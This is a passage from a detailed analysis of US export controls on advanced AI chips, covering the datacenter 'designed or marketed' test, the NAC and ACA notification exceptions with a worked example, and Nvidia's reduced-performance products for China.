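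A change in the other direction is more suspicious. A maker might delete every mention of servers from its website and argue that the card is now a desktop product. Old brochures, archived web pages and sales records would still show what it used to tell buyers. The maker has a reasonable case if it really has stopped selling the card to datacenters, but if its sales staff still offer it to them, the new website is evidence of deception.

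The law is not fully settled for conduct between these two situations. The EAR prohibit acting with "intent to evade" a license requirement. In its April comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association said BIS had historically applied this to deceptive or otherwise illegitimate conduct, not to honest planning that avoids the need for a license. It complained that some of BIS's statements that month, including one about equipment makers restructuring their supply chains, seemed to blur this distinction. It asked BIS to withdraw those statements or propose a definition of evasion with examples. Such examples would need to cover planning such as rewriting a product's marketing to fit the datacenter test.

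### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

The exporter first classifies the item itself. If it is unsure, it can send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a classification request for up to six items through the agency's online filing system, with the specifications and sales literature. The EAR set a target of 14 days for BIS to reply with each item's ECCN. An exporter with a broader question about how a rule applies can ask for an advisory opinion, which has a target of 30 days. BIS recommended an advisory opinion to a company that couldn't tell whether a research plant was doing "development" or "production", another distinction that depends on the details of a business.

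A reply from BIS is most useful for facts that don't change, such as die area. If BIS replied when the chip's brochure mentioned only desktops, an exporter can't safely rely on that answer once the maker starts selling the chip to datacenters.

An exporter that wrongly treats a datacenter chip as a desktop one may ship it without a required license. BIS can impose a civil penalty even if the mistake was honest. The maximum for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000, and it rises with inflation. BIS can also bar the company from exporting. For willful violations, the criminal maximum is a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

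Misreading an export rule can be expensive. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than seven million drives to the Chinese company Huawei without a license. According to BIS, Seagate had misinterpreted a foreign direct product rule by considering only the last stage of manufacturing. That rule depended on facts about production equipment that Seagate could look up, whereas the datacenter test gives a company more room to persuade itself of a convenient answer.

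A company can also read the test too strictly and lose sales. One commenter on the 2022 rule told the Bureau of Industry and Security that companies unsure of the rules would "over-comply" and block legitimate trade. The Semiconductor Industry Association said that reasonable companies can read the same requirement differently, so two firms with similar products may follow different rules, and the more cautious firm loses business.

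### Three older tests of purpose

Regulators and courts have dealt with this kind of problem before. The EAR have long controlled items "specially designed" for certain purposes, but for years left most uses of the term undefined. BIS introduced a general definition in October 2013. The definition covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or function described in a control. It also covers parts and accessories for use with a controlled product, but then excludes those that meet one of several conditions.

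Some of the conditions don't depend on intent. For example, screws, washers and wire are exempt, and so is a part with the same function, performance, form and fit as one already in production for an uncontrolled product. Other conditions depend on what the developer knew during development. A part is released if its developer knew it would go into both controlled and uncontrolled products, or developed it for general use with no particular product in mind. The developer can use these conditions only if it proves this with documents from the period of development, such as design plans, marketing plans, patent applications or contracts.

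This makes intent much easier to check, because a company can't write the evidence after a dispute begins. BIS could ask for the same kind of documents under the datacenter test, but for AD102 they would probably show that Nvidia planned for both markets. A mixed purpose is enough for a chip to meet the datacenter test, even though it can release a part from the "specially designed" definition. BIS would still have to decide whether it was judging the die or the card.

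The mass-market rule for encryption products relies less on the developer's intent. Many phones, laptops and programs contain encryption strong enough to fall under strict controls, but a product can move to a lighter category if the public can buy it freely. Shops must sell it from stock without restriction, and users must be able to install it without substantial help but not easily change the encryption. The product must also interest a wide range of people and businesses, who must be able to find out its price and main functions without consulting the supplier. In doubtful cases, BIS can consider the quantity, the price, the sales channels, the typical customers and the skill the product requires.

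An inspector can check most of these facts by visiting a shop or looking at a website, without seeing the developer's internal plans. A similar rule for graphics cards would be easier to apply than the present phrase. But retail availability and datacenter use can overlap. Online shops sell the L4 to anyone, and a buyer can fit it into an ordinary expansion slot, so a datacenter product might qualify as a mass-market one. BIS could exclude it by looking at typical customers, but that would bring back some of the judgment the rule was supposed to remove.

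The US Supreme Court considered almost the same wording that BIS uses in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). The Illinois village had an ordinance requiring shops to get a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs." Licensed shops had to keep records of their buyers and couldn't sell the items to minors. Flipside, a record shop that also sold pipes and other smoking accessories, sued before the village had enforced the ordinance against it, arguing that the wording was unconstitutionally vague. A federal appeals court agreed, partly because it couldn't tell whether "designed" referred to the intent of the manufacturer or the retailer.

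The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. It held that "designed" referred to the manufacturer and covered at least items whose objective features lead people to use them mainly with drugs. It called "marketed for use" "transparently clear" because the words described how a retailer deliberately displays and sells its goods. A retailer could hardly market something for a use without intending that use, so the court was willing to infer intent from the display. The village's guidelines helped, because under them an ordinary pipe could fall under the ordinance if the shop displayed it near literature encouraging drug use.

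If a court read BIS's phrase the same way, it would judge "designed" by the chip maker's work and "marketed" by the seller's conduct. A distributor that listed gaming cards beside rack servers, with advice on fitting eight cards in one machine, would be in much the same position as the shop with the pipes. The comparison isn't exact, because the ordinance regulated the shop itself, while 3A090 classifies a product that many companies may export.

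The decision also gives BIS less support than the similar wording suggests. Flipside challenged the whole ordinance before it was enforced, so it had to show that the words were vague in every application. The court left difficult individual cases for later. It tolerated more vagueness because the ordinance regulated businesses, which can read the law and ask officials what it means, and because the penalties were fines of no more than $500. An exporter can likewise ask BIS for a classification, but may face prison for a willful violation, so a court would probably expect clearer warning before upholding a conviction in a borderline case.

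In 1994 the Supreme Court went further toward an objective test in *Posters 'N' Things v. United States*, which concerned a federal ban on selling items "primarily intended or designed for use" with drugs. The court held that "primarily intended" referred to the item's likely use, not the defendant's state of mind. BIS's phrase doesn't contain "intended", so the decision doesn't directly apply. If BIS adopted a likely-use test, it could consider how buyers usually use a chip as well as what the vendor wrote about it.

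## The notification route, step by step

License Exception NAC lets a company send certain 3A090 chips to China without applying for a license. The company must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at least 25 calendar days before the export, and it can't ship until it has a confirmation number. BIS may refuse to give one, so the procedure works more like a fast license than its name suggests. *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* sets out the procedure in BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and most of the section's wording dates from April 2024.

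### Which sales qualify

NAC covers every chip in the two performance tiers except datacenter chips in the upper tier. For example, Nvidia's RTX 4090 and L40 qualify, but the L40S doesn't. High-bandwidth memory sold on its own doesn't qualify, because by December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security had excluded 3A090.c from the exception.

Exporters can also use NAC for boards and computers that contain eligible chips. In the computer entry, 4A090, the paragraph for machines with lower-tier chips was initially empty. According to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls*, BIS told exporters to check those machines against NAC's requirements anyway. If a product also falls under the stricter encryption controls, the exporter must meet the conditions of the separate encryption exception too.

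The exception applies to exports from the United States and to reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another. The destination must be Macau or a D:5 country, or the recipient must be a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. Group D:5 also includes countries such as Russia and Iran, but other parts of the EAR rule out NAC for embargoed and sanctioned countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), so China is the most important destination.

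In July 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, listed only a handful of license exceptions for 3A090 items going to these destinations. Most of the exceptions other than NAC cover special cases such as replacement parts and shipments for government agencies. An exporter making an ordinary commercial sale of a processor to a Chinese company therefore usually has to choose between NAC and a license.

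An exporter can't use NAC for a sale that needs a license under part 744 of the EAR (most of the controls on buyers and uses) or part 746 (the embargoes). This excludes sales for a supercomputer in China and sales to a company whose entry on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign organizations, covers the item.

The original text of NAC separately prohibited sales for a military end use or to a military end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security deleted that line in April 2024, calling it redundant because the general restriction already covered license requirements under part 744. Exporters still can't use NAC for military sales that part 744 controls.

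### What goes into the notice

The exporter files through SNAP-R, the online system that BIS uses for license applications. It fills in much of the same form and enters "NAC" in the box for special purposes. The form identifies the parties, the product, the quantity, the value and the intended use. The exporter must also supply three things:

- the chip's TPP
- its performance density
- a data sheet or other document showing how the item is designed and marketed, and in particular whether it is for datacenters

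The L40's performance density of 4.8 is below the upper tier's limit of 5.92, so the exporter can acknowledge that it is a datacenter product without losing eligibility. The RTX 4090's two numbers place it in the upper tier, so its eligibility depends on the data sheet. The notice is one of the few occasions when BIS routinely receives evidence about the datacenter test. An exporter of the RTX 4080, which Note 2 excludes, applies the same test without sending BIS anything.

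A reseller may not know the die area it needs to calculate density. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS recommended such exporters authorize BIS to ask the chip's designer or manufacturer for the figure, though the agency said it would probably already have it.

The exporter also needs a written purchase order before it ships. Commercial samples don't need one, but a sample going to China still requires a notice. The quantity and value in the notice don't have to match the purchase order, because the exporter may include an estimate of future sales. It can then make several shipments of the same item to the same end user under one notice, as long as it has a purchase order for each shipment and stays within the notice's total quantity and value.

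In its filing guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limits each notice to six items, one ultimate consignee and one end user. The ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the goods, and it may also be the end user. BIS returns a notice without reviewing it if it names more than one ultimate consignee or more than one end user. A distributor can't be a party to the notice.

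NAC covers consumer cards, but these limits suit a sale to one business better than retail. Gaming cards usually pass from a manufacturer through distributors and shops to customers whom the exporter can't name in advance. An importer that wants 5,000 cards for Chinese shops has no single end user to put on the form, and if it is a distributor, BIS won't accept it as a party.

### How BIS responds

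The 25 days begin when the notice is registered in SNAP-R. BIS can tell the exporter at any point during that period that a license is required. If BIS hasn't contacted the exporter by the twenty-fifth day, the exporter can't treat that as permission. BIS's tracking system, STELA, will show either a confirmation number or a refusal. The count pauses during a lapse in government funding, a catastrophic event, such as extreme weather, that disrupts government services, or a system failure lasting several days.

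This is much quicker than the ordinary licensing timetable, under which the government has 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review ordinary applications. Section 740.8 gives BIS the decision on a NAC notice and doesn't mention any other agency.

The section doesn't specify grounds for refusal either. BIS told exporters only that it would "require a license application for any notifications that raise concerns", Export Compliance Daily reported. Even after an exporter calculates that a chip is in the lower tier, it can't work out whether BIS will object to an export of 500 of them.

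BIS may object to the chip or to the buyer. If it decides from the data sheet that an upper-tier chip is a datacenter product, the same reasoning would apply to every exporter of that model. If it distrusts the buyer, the exporter may still be able to sell the same chip to someone else.

After a refusal, the exporter must apply for a license if it wants to continue, and it has some chance of getting one. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial for chips that qualify for NAC with case-by-case review under its main end-use control for advanced computing. The bureau described these chips as "less sensitive" items.

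A confirmation is valid only for the exporter that filed the notice, so two resellers of the same card each need their own confirmation. BIS said it expected duplicate notices for this reason.

The exporter then declares the shipment in the Automated Export System, the US government's database of exports. A notice to filers, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C67 ((NAC) (Notification required)) and C68* (2024), tells them to enter the code C67 and the confirmation number, which is the letter A and six digits. The database returns an error if they don't follow the reporting instructions.

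### From an order in Shanghai to a shipment

Suppose an animation studio in Shanghai orders 80 RTX 4090 cards from a reseller in California at $2,000 each. The studio expects to need 200 cards over the next year. The reseller confirms that the card can qualify for NAC.

It then checks the studio and its owners against the government's lists of restricted parties and asks what the cards are for. The studio says it will use them to render films. The supercomputer control is unlikely to apply to an installation of this size. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 82.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so 200 cards would provide about 16.5 petaflops, far below the 200 petaflops in BIS's definition.

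The reseller files a notice for 200 cards worth $400,000, naming the studio as both consignee and end user. It gives the chip's TPP and performance density and attaches the data sheet, in which Nvidia markets the card for gaming computers. SNAP-R registers the notice on June 3, so the result is due on June 28. If the government shut down for ten days in the middle of June, the result would be due on July 8.

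On June 28, STELA shows a confirmation number. The reseller enters the number and the code C67 in the export declaration, then ships the 80 cards.

In October the studio orders the other 120. The reseller needs the new purchase order but not a new notice, because the two shipments add up to exactly 200 cards and $400,000. If the price had risen to $2,200 per card, the second order would have brought the total to $424,000, and the reseller couldn't have shipped all of it under the original notice.

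The following spring, the studio sells 50 of the cards to an AI company in Beijing. The reseller has no part in this sale. The studio doesn't have to notify BIS, because another license exception covers sales within China.

### The split between NAC and ACA

That other exception is ACA. When BIS created NAC in October 2023, one exception covered both the shipments that required a notice and those that didn't. Exporters declared the first kind under code C67 and the second under C68. On April 4, 2024, BIS separated them, so that NAC now always involves a notice and ACA never does. Both have the same exclusion for upper-tier datacenter chips. Under the April 2024 text, they divide transactions like this:

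| Transaction | Exception | Notice to BIS? |
|---|---|---|
| Export or reexport to China, Macau or another eligible D:5 destination | NAC | Yes |
| Export or reexport to a company elsewhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | NAC | Yes |
| Export or reexport to any other company in a D:1 or D:4 country outside D:5 and Macau | ACA | No |
| Transfer between companies within China, Macau or another eligible D:5 destination | ACA | No |

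The rule in the second row prevents a Chinese company from avoiding the notice by having chips delivered to a foreign subsidiary. BIS presented this as a clarification, and the March 2024 notice about declaration codes had already described the requirement the same way.

Exporters generally can't use NAC when part 744 requires a license. The license requirement for Chinese-owned companies in places that otherwise needed no license was in part 744, so BIS had to write an exception into section 740.8 that lets exporters use NAC despite that requirement.

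The regulation leaves unclear whether a dealer in a D:4 country needs a license to sell an RTX 4090 to a Chinese-owned company in the same country. NAC covers only exports and reexports, and this card doesn't cross a border. ACA covers transfers within D:4 countries, but its text excludes recipients with Chinese parent companies, wherever the recipients are. Under a literal reading, neither exception applies and the dealer needs a license. However, in the explanation that accompanied the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that ACA would authorize transfers within a country to companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The regulation's text would normally prevail over the explanation, so the dealer would take a risk by relying on ACA.

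The April rule also closed a way of using the exceptions to escape unrelated controls. Some computers needed a license for almost every country before BIS wrote the chip rules. Under the October 2023 text, a manufacturer could have loosened the controls on such a computer by adding a 3A090 chip, which moved the computer to a ".z" paragraph that applied to fewer countries and allowed the use of NAC. BIS restored the older controls alongside the new ones.

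### What BIS learns and what it misses

Through NAC, BIS learns who wants to buy chips, how many they want and what they say they will do with them before the exporter ships them. BIS can stop the sale without writing a new rule or putting the buyer on a public list. It also receives notices from competing exporters, so it can see when one buyer is ordering chips from several sellers, each of which may know only about its own order.

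This information can become out of date as soon as the chips arrive. ACA lets the first buyer transfer them to another company in China without a notice. The first buyer still needs a purchase order and must not sell to a recipient or for a use that requires a license under part 744. But BIS doesn't review the sale in advance, so BIS relies on a Chinese company to know and follow American rules. BIS can ask about the first buyer's reputation when it reviews the notice, but it may never learn who the second buyer is.

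An exporter that knows about a planned resale can't name the first buyer as the end user, because that would be a false statement to the government. Excluding distributors also makes it harder to use an obvious middleman. Neither safeguard helps if the buyer conceals its plans or changes them later.

The gap may be larger for graphics cards assembled in China. A chip that enters the country for assembly needs NAC or a license, but the Chinese card maker's sale of the finished card to a local customer is a transfer within China. If BIS had accepted the card maker as the end user of the chips, it would receive no notice identifying the customers.

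BIS also reviews an estimate of future sales rather than each order. Section 740.8 sets no expiry date for a confirmation, so the exporter may ship long after BIS considered the buyer. The exporter has to keep checking whether the buyer has become a restricted party, but it doesn't have to notify BIS of a change in the buyer's business that creates no license requirement.

For shipments from the United States, the government can use export declarations to check that the exporter has stayed within the approved quantity. It can't do this as easily for shipments from other countries. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and a shipment from Taiwan to China requires a NAC notice but no declaration in the Automated Export System. BIS would have to ask for the seller's records to find out how many chips it sent.

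In January 2025, BIS tried to require more information in the notice. The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) would have required exporters to also give the chip's memory bandwidth, list all NAC and license approvals for the end user over the previous 12 months, and say whether the chips were going into a computing cluster. For a cluster, the notice would also have included its total TPP once complete, and whether only a company from the United States or an allied country would use it or whether others would have access, for example through a cloud service.

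These questions would have filled gaps, since TPP and performance density leave out memory and are calculated for one chip at a time. BIS can work out from the present notice that the studio's 200 cards have a combined TPP of more than a million, but the notice doesn't have to mention other chips the studio already owns. The answer to the cluster question would have given the total including those chips, but it wouldn't have revealed a resale after delivery. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

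### How much exporters use it

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created NAC in October 2023, it forecast about 3,000 notices a year, almost twice the 1,600 extra license applications it had expected from the entire 2022 rule. If exporters filed evenly through the year, BIS would receive about eight notices a day and have about 200 under review at any time.

The forecast suggests that BIS expected NAC to become a regular channel for trade, but it doesn't show how many notices companies filed or how many BIS refused. The refusal rate would also be hard to interpret alone. A high rate could mean that BIS was strict about buyers or that exporters often filed for chips that didn't qualify, while a low rate could mean that BIS rarely objected or that exporters didn't file when they expected an objection. Judging how strict the review is would also require knowing why BIS refused notices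 and how many of the refused exporters later got a license.

Nvidia seems to have seen the notice requirement as a drawback. In November 2023 its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was working on products for each regulatory category, including some for which the government didn't want advance notice of every shipment. A vendor with many customers can avoid both the 25-day wait and the chance of a refusal by selling a product outside 3A090.

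### The exception after the 2026 changes

BIS left NAC available when it issued new guidance on Chinese-owned companies in 2026. The guidance addressed uncertainty created by the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the license requirement for upper-tier chips going to these companies from part 744 into a new worldwide requirement in part 742. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, some exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

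The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), issued on May 31, answered that the older requirement still applied, wherever the company is located, unless a permitted license exception such as NAC is available. A Chinese company's office in Germany could therefore receive an RTX 4090 after a successful notice, while an L40S would need a license. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated on June 17, confirmed that the guidance also covers computers and other products containing upper-tier chips.

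The guidance didn't require legitimate datacenter operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had. BIS said this would hold until further notice.

The interim final rule of November 19, 2026 formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. This doesn't by itself abolish NAC or ACA, because BIS created both before the AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule does amend part 740 of the EAR, which includes section 740.8, but neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of main changes mentions NAC or ACA. NAC's coverage of processors going to China was the same in the 2024 and 2025 versions of section 740.8, so a return to the earlier wording wouldn't change it.

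The November rule indirectly limits some sales through a new control, in part 744, on datacenters that supply computing power remotely to Chinese companies. When this control requires a license, an exporter can't use a NAC notice instead unless BIS has made an exception to the general restriction in section 740.8. About 2,270 RTX 4090 cards would reach the control's threshold.

The wording of section 740.8 matters more for ACA. The AI Diffusion Rule had extended ACA to every country outside D:5 and Macau, except for sales to companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau. Under the 2024 text, ACA reached only D:1 and D:4 countries. Those groups don't include the five countries, among them Singapore, that BIS added to the license requirement in November. ACA covers non-datacenter chips going to these five countries if its 2025 wording survived, but not if BIS restored the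 2024 wording without adding them.

Under the narrower version, a reseller could send an RTX 4090 to a studio in Shanghai after notifying BIS, but would need a license to send the same card to a locally owned studio in Singapore. NAC wouldn't help, because it covers Singapore only when the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The November rule exempts companies in the five countries, subject to reporting, if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, but the Singaporean studio wouldn't qualify. This result would be strange, because it fits poorly with BIS's aim of preventing diversion through the five countries.

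## How chip makers have responded to the line

A chip maker that wants to keep selling to China can reduce a chip's performance below the thresholds or change how it describes and packages the product. Nvidia has repeatedly reduced the performance of both datacenter chips and gaming cards. There is no publicly documented case of a chip maker renaming, repackaging or re-marketing a product to change its status under the datacenter test. However, Nvidia sells some cards in separate server and workstation editions that use the same silicon.

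### Datacenter chips built below the thresholds

Nvidia first responded to the October 2022 rule by selling products with transfer rates below the rule's threshold. In November 2022 it announced the A800, a version of its A100 with links running at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in March 2023. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips in these products as basically identical to the originals, apart from the slower links and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic. Both products came under control when BIS dropped the transfer rate from the thresholds in October 2023.

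Nvidia then reversed its approach with its next flagship for China, the H20, which has the same 900-gigabyte-per-second links as the H100 but only 15 percent of its TPP. Reports of the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, appeared in November 2023, within weeks of the new rule, and Nvidia was taking orders for the H20 by early 2024. The figures below use Nvidia's 8-bit speeds without sparsity.

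| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Why it is outside both tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2368 | 2.9 | TPP is below 2400 and density is below 3.2 |
| L20 | 1912 | 3.14 | TPP is below 2400 and density is below 3.2 |
| L2 | 1544 | 5.2 | TPP is below 1600 |

The H20, L20 and L2 are all datacenter products, so Note 2 doesn't exclude them from 3A090. They fall outside it only because of their performance figures. The H20 is 1.3 percent below the TPP limit of 2400, the L20 is about 2 percent below the density limit of 3.2, and the L2 is 3.5 percent below the TPP floor of 1600.

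The L20 uses the same die design as the L40, which exporters can send to China under NAC. Nvidia gave up about a third of the L40's TPP to make a product that needed no notice. This fits Nvidia's plan to avoid advance notices, which Colette Kress had outlined to investors that November.

### New limits on the H20

The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the standard H100. TPP and performance density do not measure memory capacity or bandwidth.

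On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20 products that quarter before the requirement took effect and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308 and expected to lose up to $800 million.

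The new requirement also covers any other chip that achieves the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", as Nvidia put it in its August 2026 quarterly report. The government imposed the requirement by informing companies individually and left the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged. An exporter could therefore read 3A090 correctly and still not know that an H20 needed a license.

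There was evidence that the H20 was useful for training. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines the code that the Chinese company Tencent released with Hunyuan-Large, a language model from November 2024. Tencent wrote in its documentation that it had trained the model on H20s, and the training script was set up for groups of eight GPUs connected by fast datacenter networking. The paper uses this case to argue against performance thresholds in general, because better software keeps making slower chips more useful. The same evidence could also support adding a memory threshold, which is closer to what the government did.

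Since then, licensing decisions in Washington and Beijing have affected sales more than chip design has. The US government began granting licenses for the H20 in August 2025, but Nvidia says Chinese restrictions prevented it from selling its H20 inventory. In December 2025 the US agreed to let approved customers buy the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this cut the gap between the most powerful Nvidia chip available in the US and the most powerful exportable one from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

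Nvidia's sales to China were uneven even after the US licensed them. In August 2026 the company reported that it had shipped only a fraction of the H200s its licenses allowed. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that sales of licensed Hopper products (the H200's generation) then rose to $2.4 billion in the third quarter, but by mid-November the company had stopped shipping them.

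### Gaming cards trimmed for China

On the day BIS announced its October 2023 rule, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new license requirement would cover the RTX 4090 along with its datacenter chips. Six days later, the government made the requirement effective immediately for Nvidia products that had a TPP of at least 4800 and were designed or marketed for datacenters, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia named the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as examples. The RTX 4090 also exceeds 4800, but it is a gaming card that wasn't designed or marketed for datacenters, so the requirement didn't apply to it until November 17.

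After that date, exporters could have used NAC for the RTX 4090. Nvidia instead made a slower version, the RTX 4090 D, which it announced in December 2023 and began selling in China in January 2024. It did the same with its next generation of cards.

| Card | On sale | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 5285 | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090 D | January 2024 | 4708 | 1,008 |
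| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 6704 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 D | January 2025 | 4750 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | August 2025 | 4750 | 1,344 |

Nvidia advertises the newer cards in "AI TOPS", which counts 4-bit operations with sparsity. Tom's Hardware lists 3,352 for the RTX 5090 and 2,375 for both Chinese versions. Halving these numbers removes the effect of sparsity, and multiplying by 4 bits gives the TPP, so the RTX 5090 D has a TPP of 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750.

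Nvidia made the two reductions differently. On the RTX 4090 D, it disabled about 11 percent of the processing cores, which also slows games a little. The RTX 5090 D has all 21,760 cores of the RTX 5090 and the same clock speeds, memory and ray-tracing performance (ray tracing simulates light in games), but 29 percent less AI performance (TechNode, 2025). This second method lowers the number that BIS regulates with little effect on gaming performance.

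Even after trimming, the RTX 4090 D and RTX 5090 D have performance densities of 7.7 and 6.3, which put them in the upper tier of 3A090. They are outside the entry only because Note 2 excludes them. Note 2 didn't cover the H20, so Nvidia had to keep it below much lower limits.

A few months after the RTX 5090 D went on sale, new rules stopped Nvidia from selling it in China, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 D V2 Coming To China*. Its replacement has the same TPP but a quarter less memory and memory bandwidth. TweakTown's *NVIDIA launches RTX 5090 D V2 in China for 16,499 yuan* attributes the change to a US bandwidth limit of about 1.4 terabytes per second.

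That limit is well below the H20's 4 terabytes per second, the benchmark in Nvidia's description of the April 2025 requirement. Intel reportedly gave its Chinese customers the same figure of 1.4 terabytes per second that month, which makes it more credible. If the figure is right, the government restricted a gaming card that Note 2 excluded because of its memory bandwidth, which affects neither TPP nor the datacenter test.

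### Server and workstation editions

None of these products was relabelled. The RTX 5090 D was a gaming card, and named as one, from the start, and its status depended on a real reduction in speed. The H20 and the smaller chips related to it remained datacenter products.

Nvidia's practice of selling professional cards in two editions comes closest to a difference in packaging alone. Its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has a TPP of about 8000 in both the Workstation Edition and the fanless Server Edition. An exporter can notify BIS under NAC for the workstation card, provided no other license requirement applies, but needs a license for the server card. In 2026 Nvidia also announced a Server Edition of the smaller RTX PRO 4500.

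Nvidia was selling separate workstation and server editions before the test existed. In October 2020 it announced the RTX A6000 for workstations and the A40 for servers, both built on the same die design, so the practice isn't evidence of a response to BIS. A company trying to hide datacenter sales would also have little reason to add a server edition, which plainly meets the datacenter test. But the server edition does make the workstation edition easier to defend, because Nvidia can point to the server edition as its datacenter product.

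A company that sells both server and workstation editions of a card has little need to relabel either, because it can keep the server edition out of China and sell more of the workstation edition there. Recent reports about Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, introduced in September 2026, suggest how large such sales could become.

Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, describes the RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition, which has 84 gigabytes of error-correcting memory. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* reports that its GPU has the same configuration as the RTX 5090's, although the professional card was listed at $17,999 and the gaming card launched at $1,999. TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU with 84GB of GDDR7* (2026) gives the professional card's memory bandwidth as 1.4 terabytes per second,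 which is lower than the RTX 5090's and close to the reported limit.

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* relayed reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered three million of the cards for AI, of which Nvidia could supply about 10 percent. A month later, its *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* put the orders at $70 billion. The implied supply also differs, from $3.5 billion of cards in the first article to $700 million in the second. Buyers who expect a shortage may also order far more than they need. Even $700 million would buy about 39,000 cards at the list price.

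Both articles call the card export-compliant. An exporter could ship it to China without a license or notice only if it had a TPP below 4800 and counted as a workstation card. Its core count doesn't rule out a TPP that low, because the RTX 5090 D has the same number of cores and a TPP of 4750.

If the reports are accurate, the orders show that the buyers want to use the cards in datacenters, but not that Nvidia designed or marketed them for that purpose. Still, three of China's largest datacenter operators wouldn't buy workstation cards in these quantities for desktop use, and Nvidia would know that. BIS would have to decide whether knowingly filling such orders counts as marketing, or whether marketing requires promoting the card for servers. Nvidia's sales proposals and technical support for these customers would be better evidence than the word "Workstation" in the card's name.

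Promoting a card for AI isn't enough to meet the test, because the regulation refers only to datacenters and the same AI software might run on a desktop or in a server rack. On its product page, for example, Nvidia promotes the GeForce RTX 5090 for developing and running AI models on the buyer's own PC.

Nvidia says the French competition authority is asking whether gaming and datacenter GPUs are separate product categories, and warns that the inquiry could affect export controls on gaming products sold in France and the rest of Europe. The authority's conclusion wouldn't bind BIS, but a finding that customers treat the two as interchangeable would be hard to reconcile with a rule that separates them.

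### Gaming cards above 4800

The TPP limit in Note 2 has stayed at 4800 while gaming cards have become faster. The table gives the TPP of Nvidia's top two desktop gaming cards at the launch of each generation.

| Generation launched | Top card | TPP | Next card | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | RTX 2080 Ti | 1821 | RTX 2080 | 1357 |
| 2020 | RTX 3090 | 2272 | RTX 3080 | 1904 |
| 2022 | RTX 4090 | 5285 | RTX 4080 | 3119 |
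| 2025 | RTX 5090 | 6704 | RTX 5080 | 3602 |

Nvidia's top gaming card passed the TPP limit in 2022, a year before BIS set it. The RTX 5090 exceeds the limit by 40 percent, and the next card down is still 25 percent below it. AMD's fastest gaming card of the 2025 generation, the RX 9070 XT, has a TPP of about 3100.

The RTX 5090 has 1.27 times the TPP of the RTX 4090. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for datacenter GPUs, it would have had about three times as much as the 4090. If the next card down keeps improving as slowly as it did between 2022 and 2025, it will need two more generations to reach the 4800 limit, but another jump like the one in 2022 would take it past the limit in one.

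The number of gaming models that need a notice has grown slowly, to one in each of the last two generations. A few workstation cards are also above the limit, including the RTX 6000 Ada, at 5828, and the Workstation Edition of the RTX PRO 6000. The number of notices may have grown even less, because a Chinese shop that stocks the RTX 4090 D doesn't need a notice for the RTX 4090. The RTX 5090 may not qualify for the notice route in practice, because its memory bandwidth exceeds the limit that reportedly ended sales of the RTX 5090 D.

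Nvidia has had to cut more performance from each new top gaming card to avoid the notice. It had to remove 11 percent of the RTX 4090's TPP and 29 percent of the RTX 5090's. If the next top card's TPP rose by another 27 percent, a version for China would have to lose about 44 percent. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that export controls may have a greater effect on its competitiveness as gaming GPUs get faster.

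### The argument over building to the line

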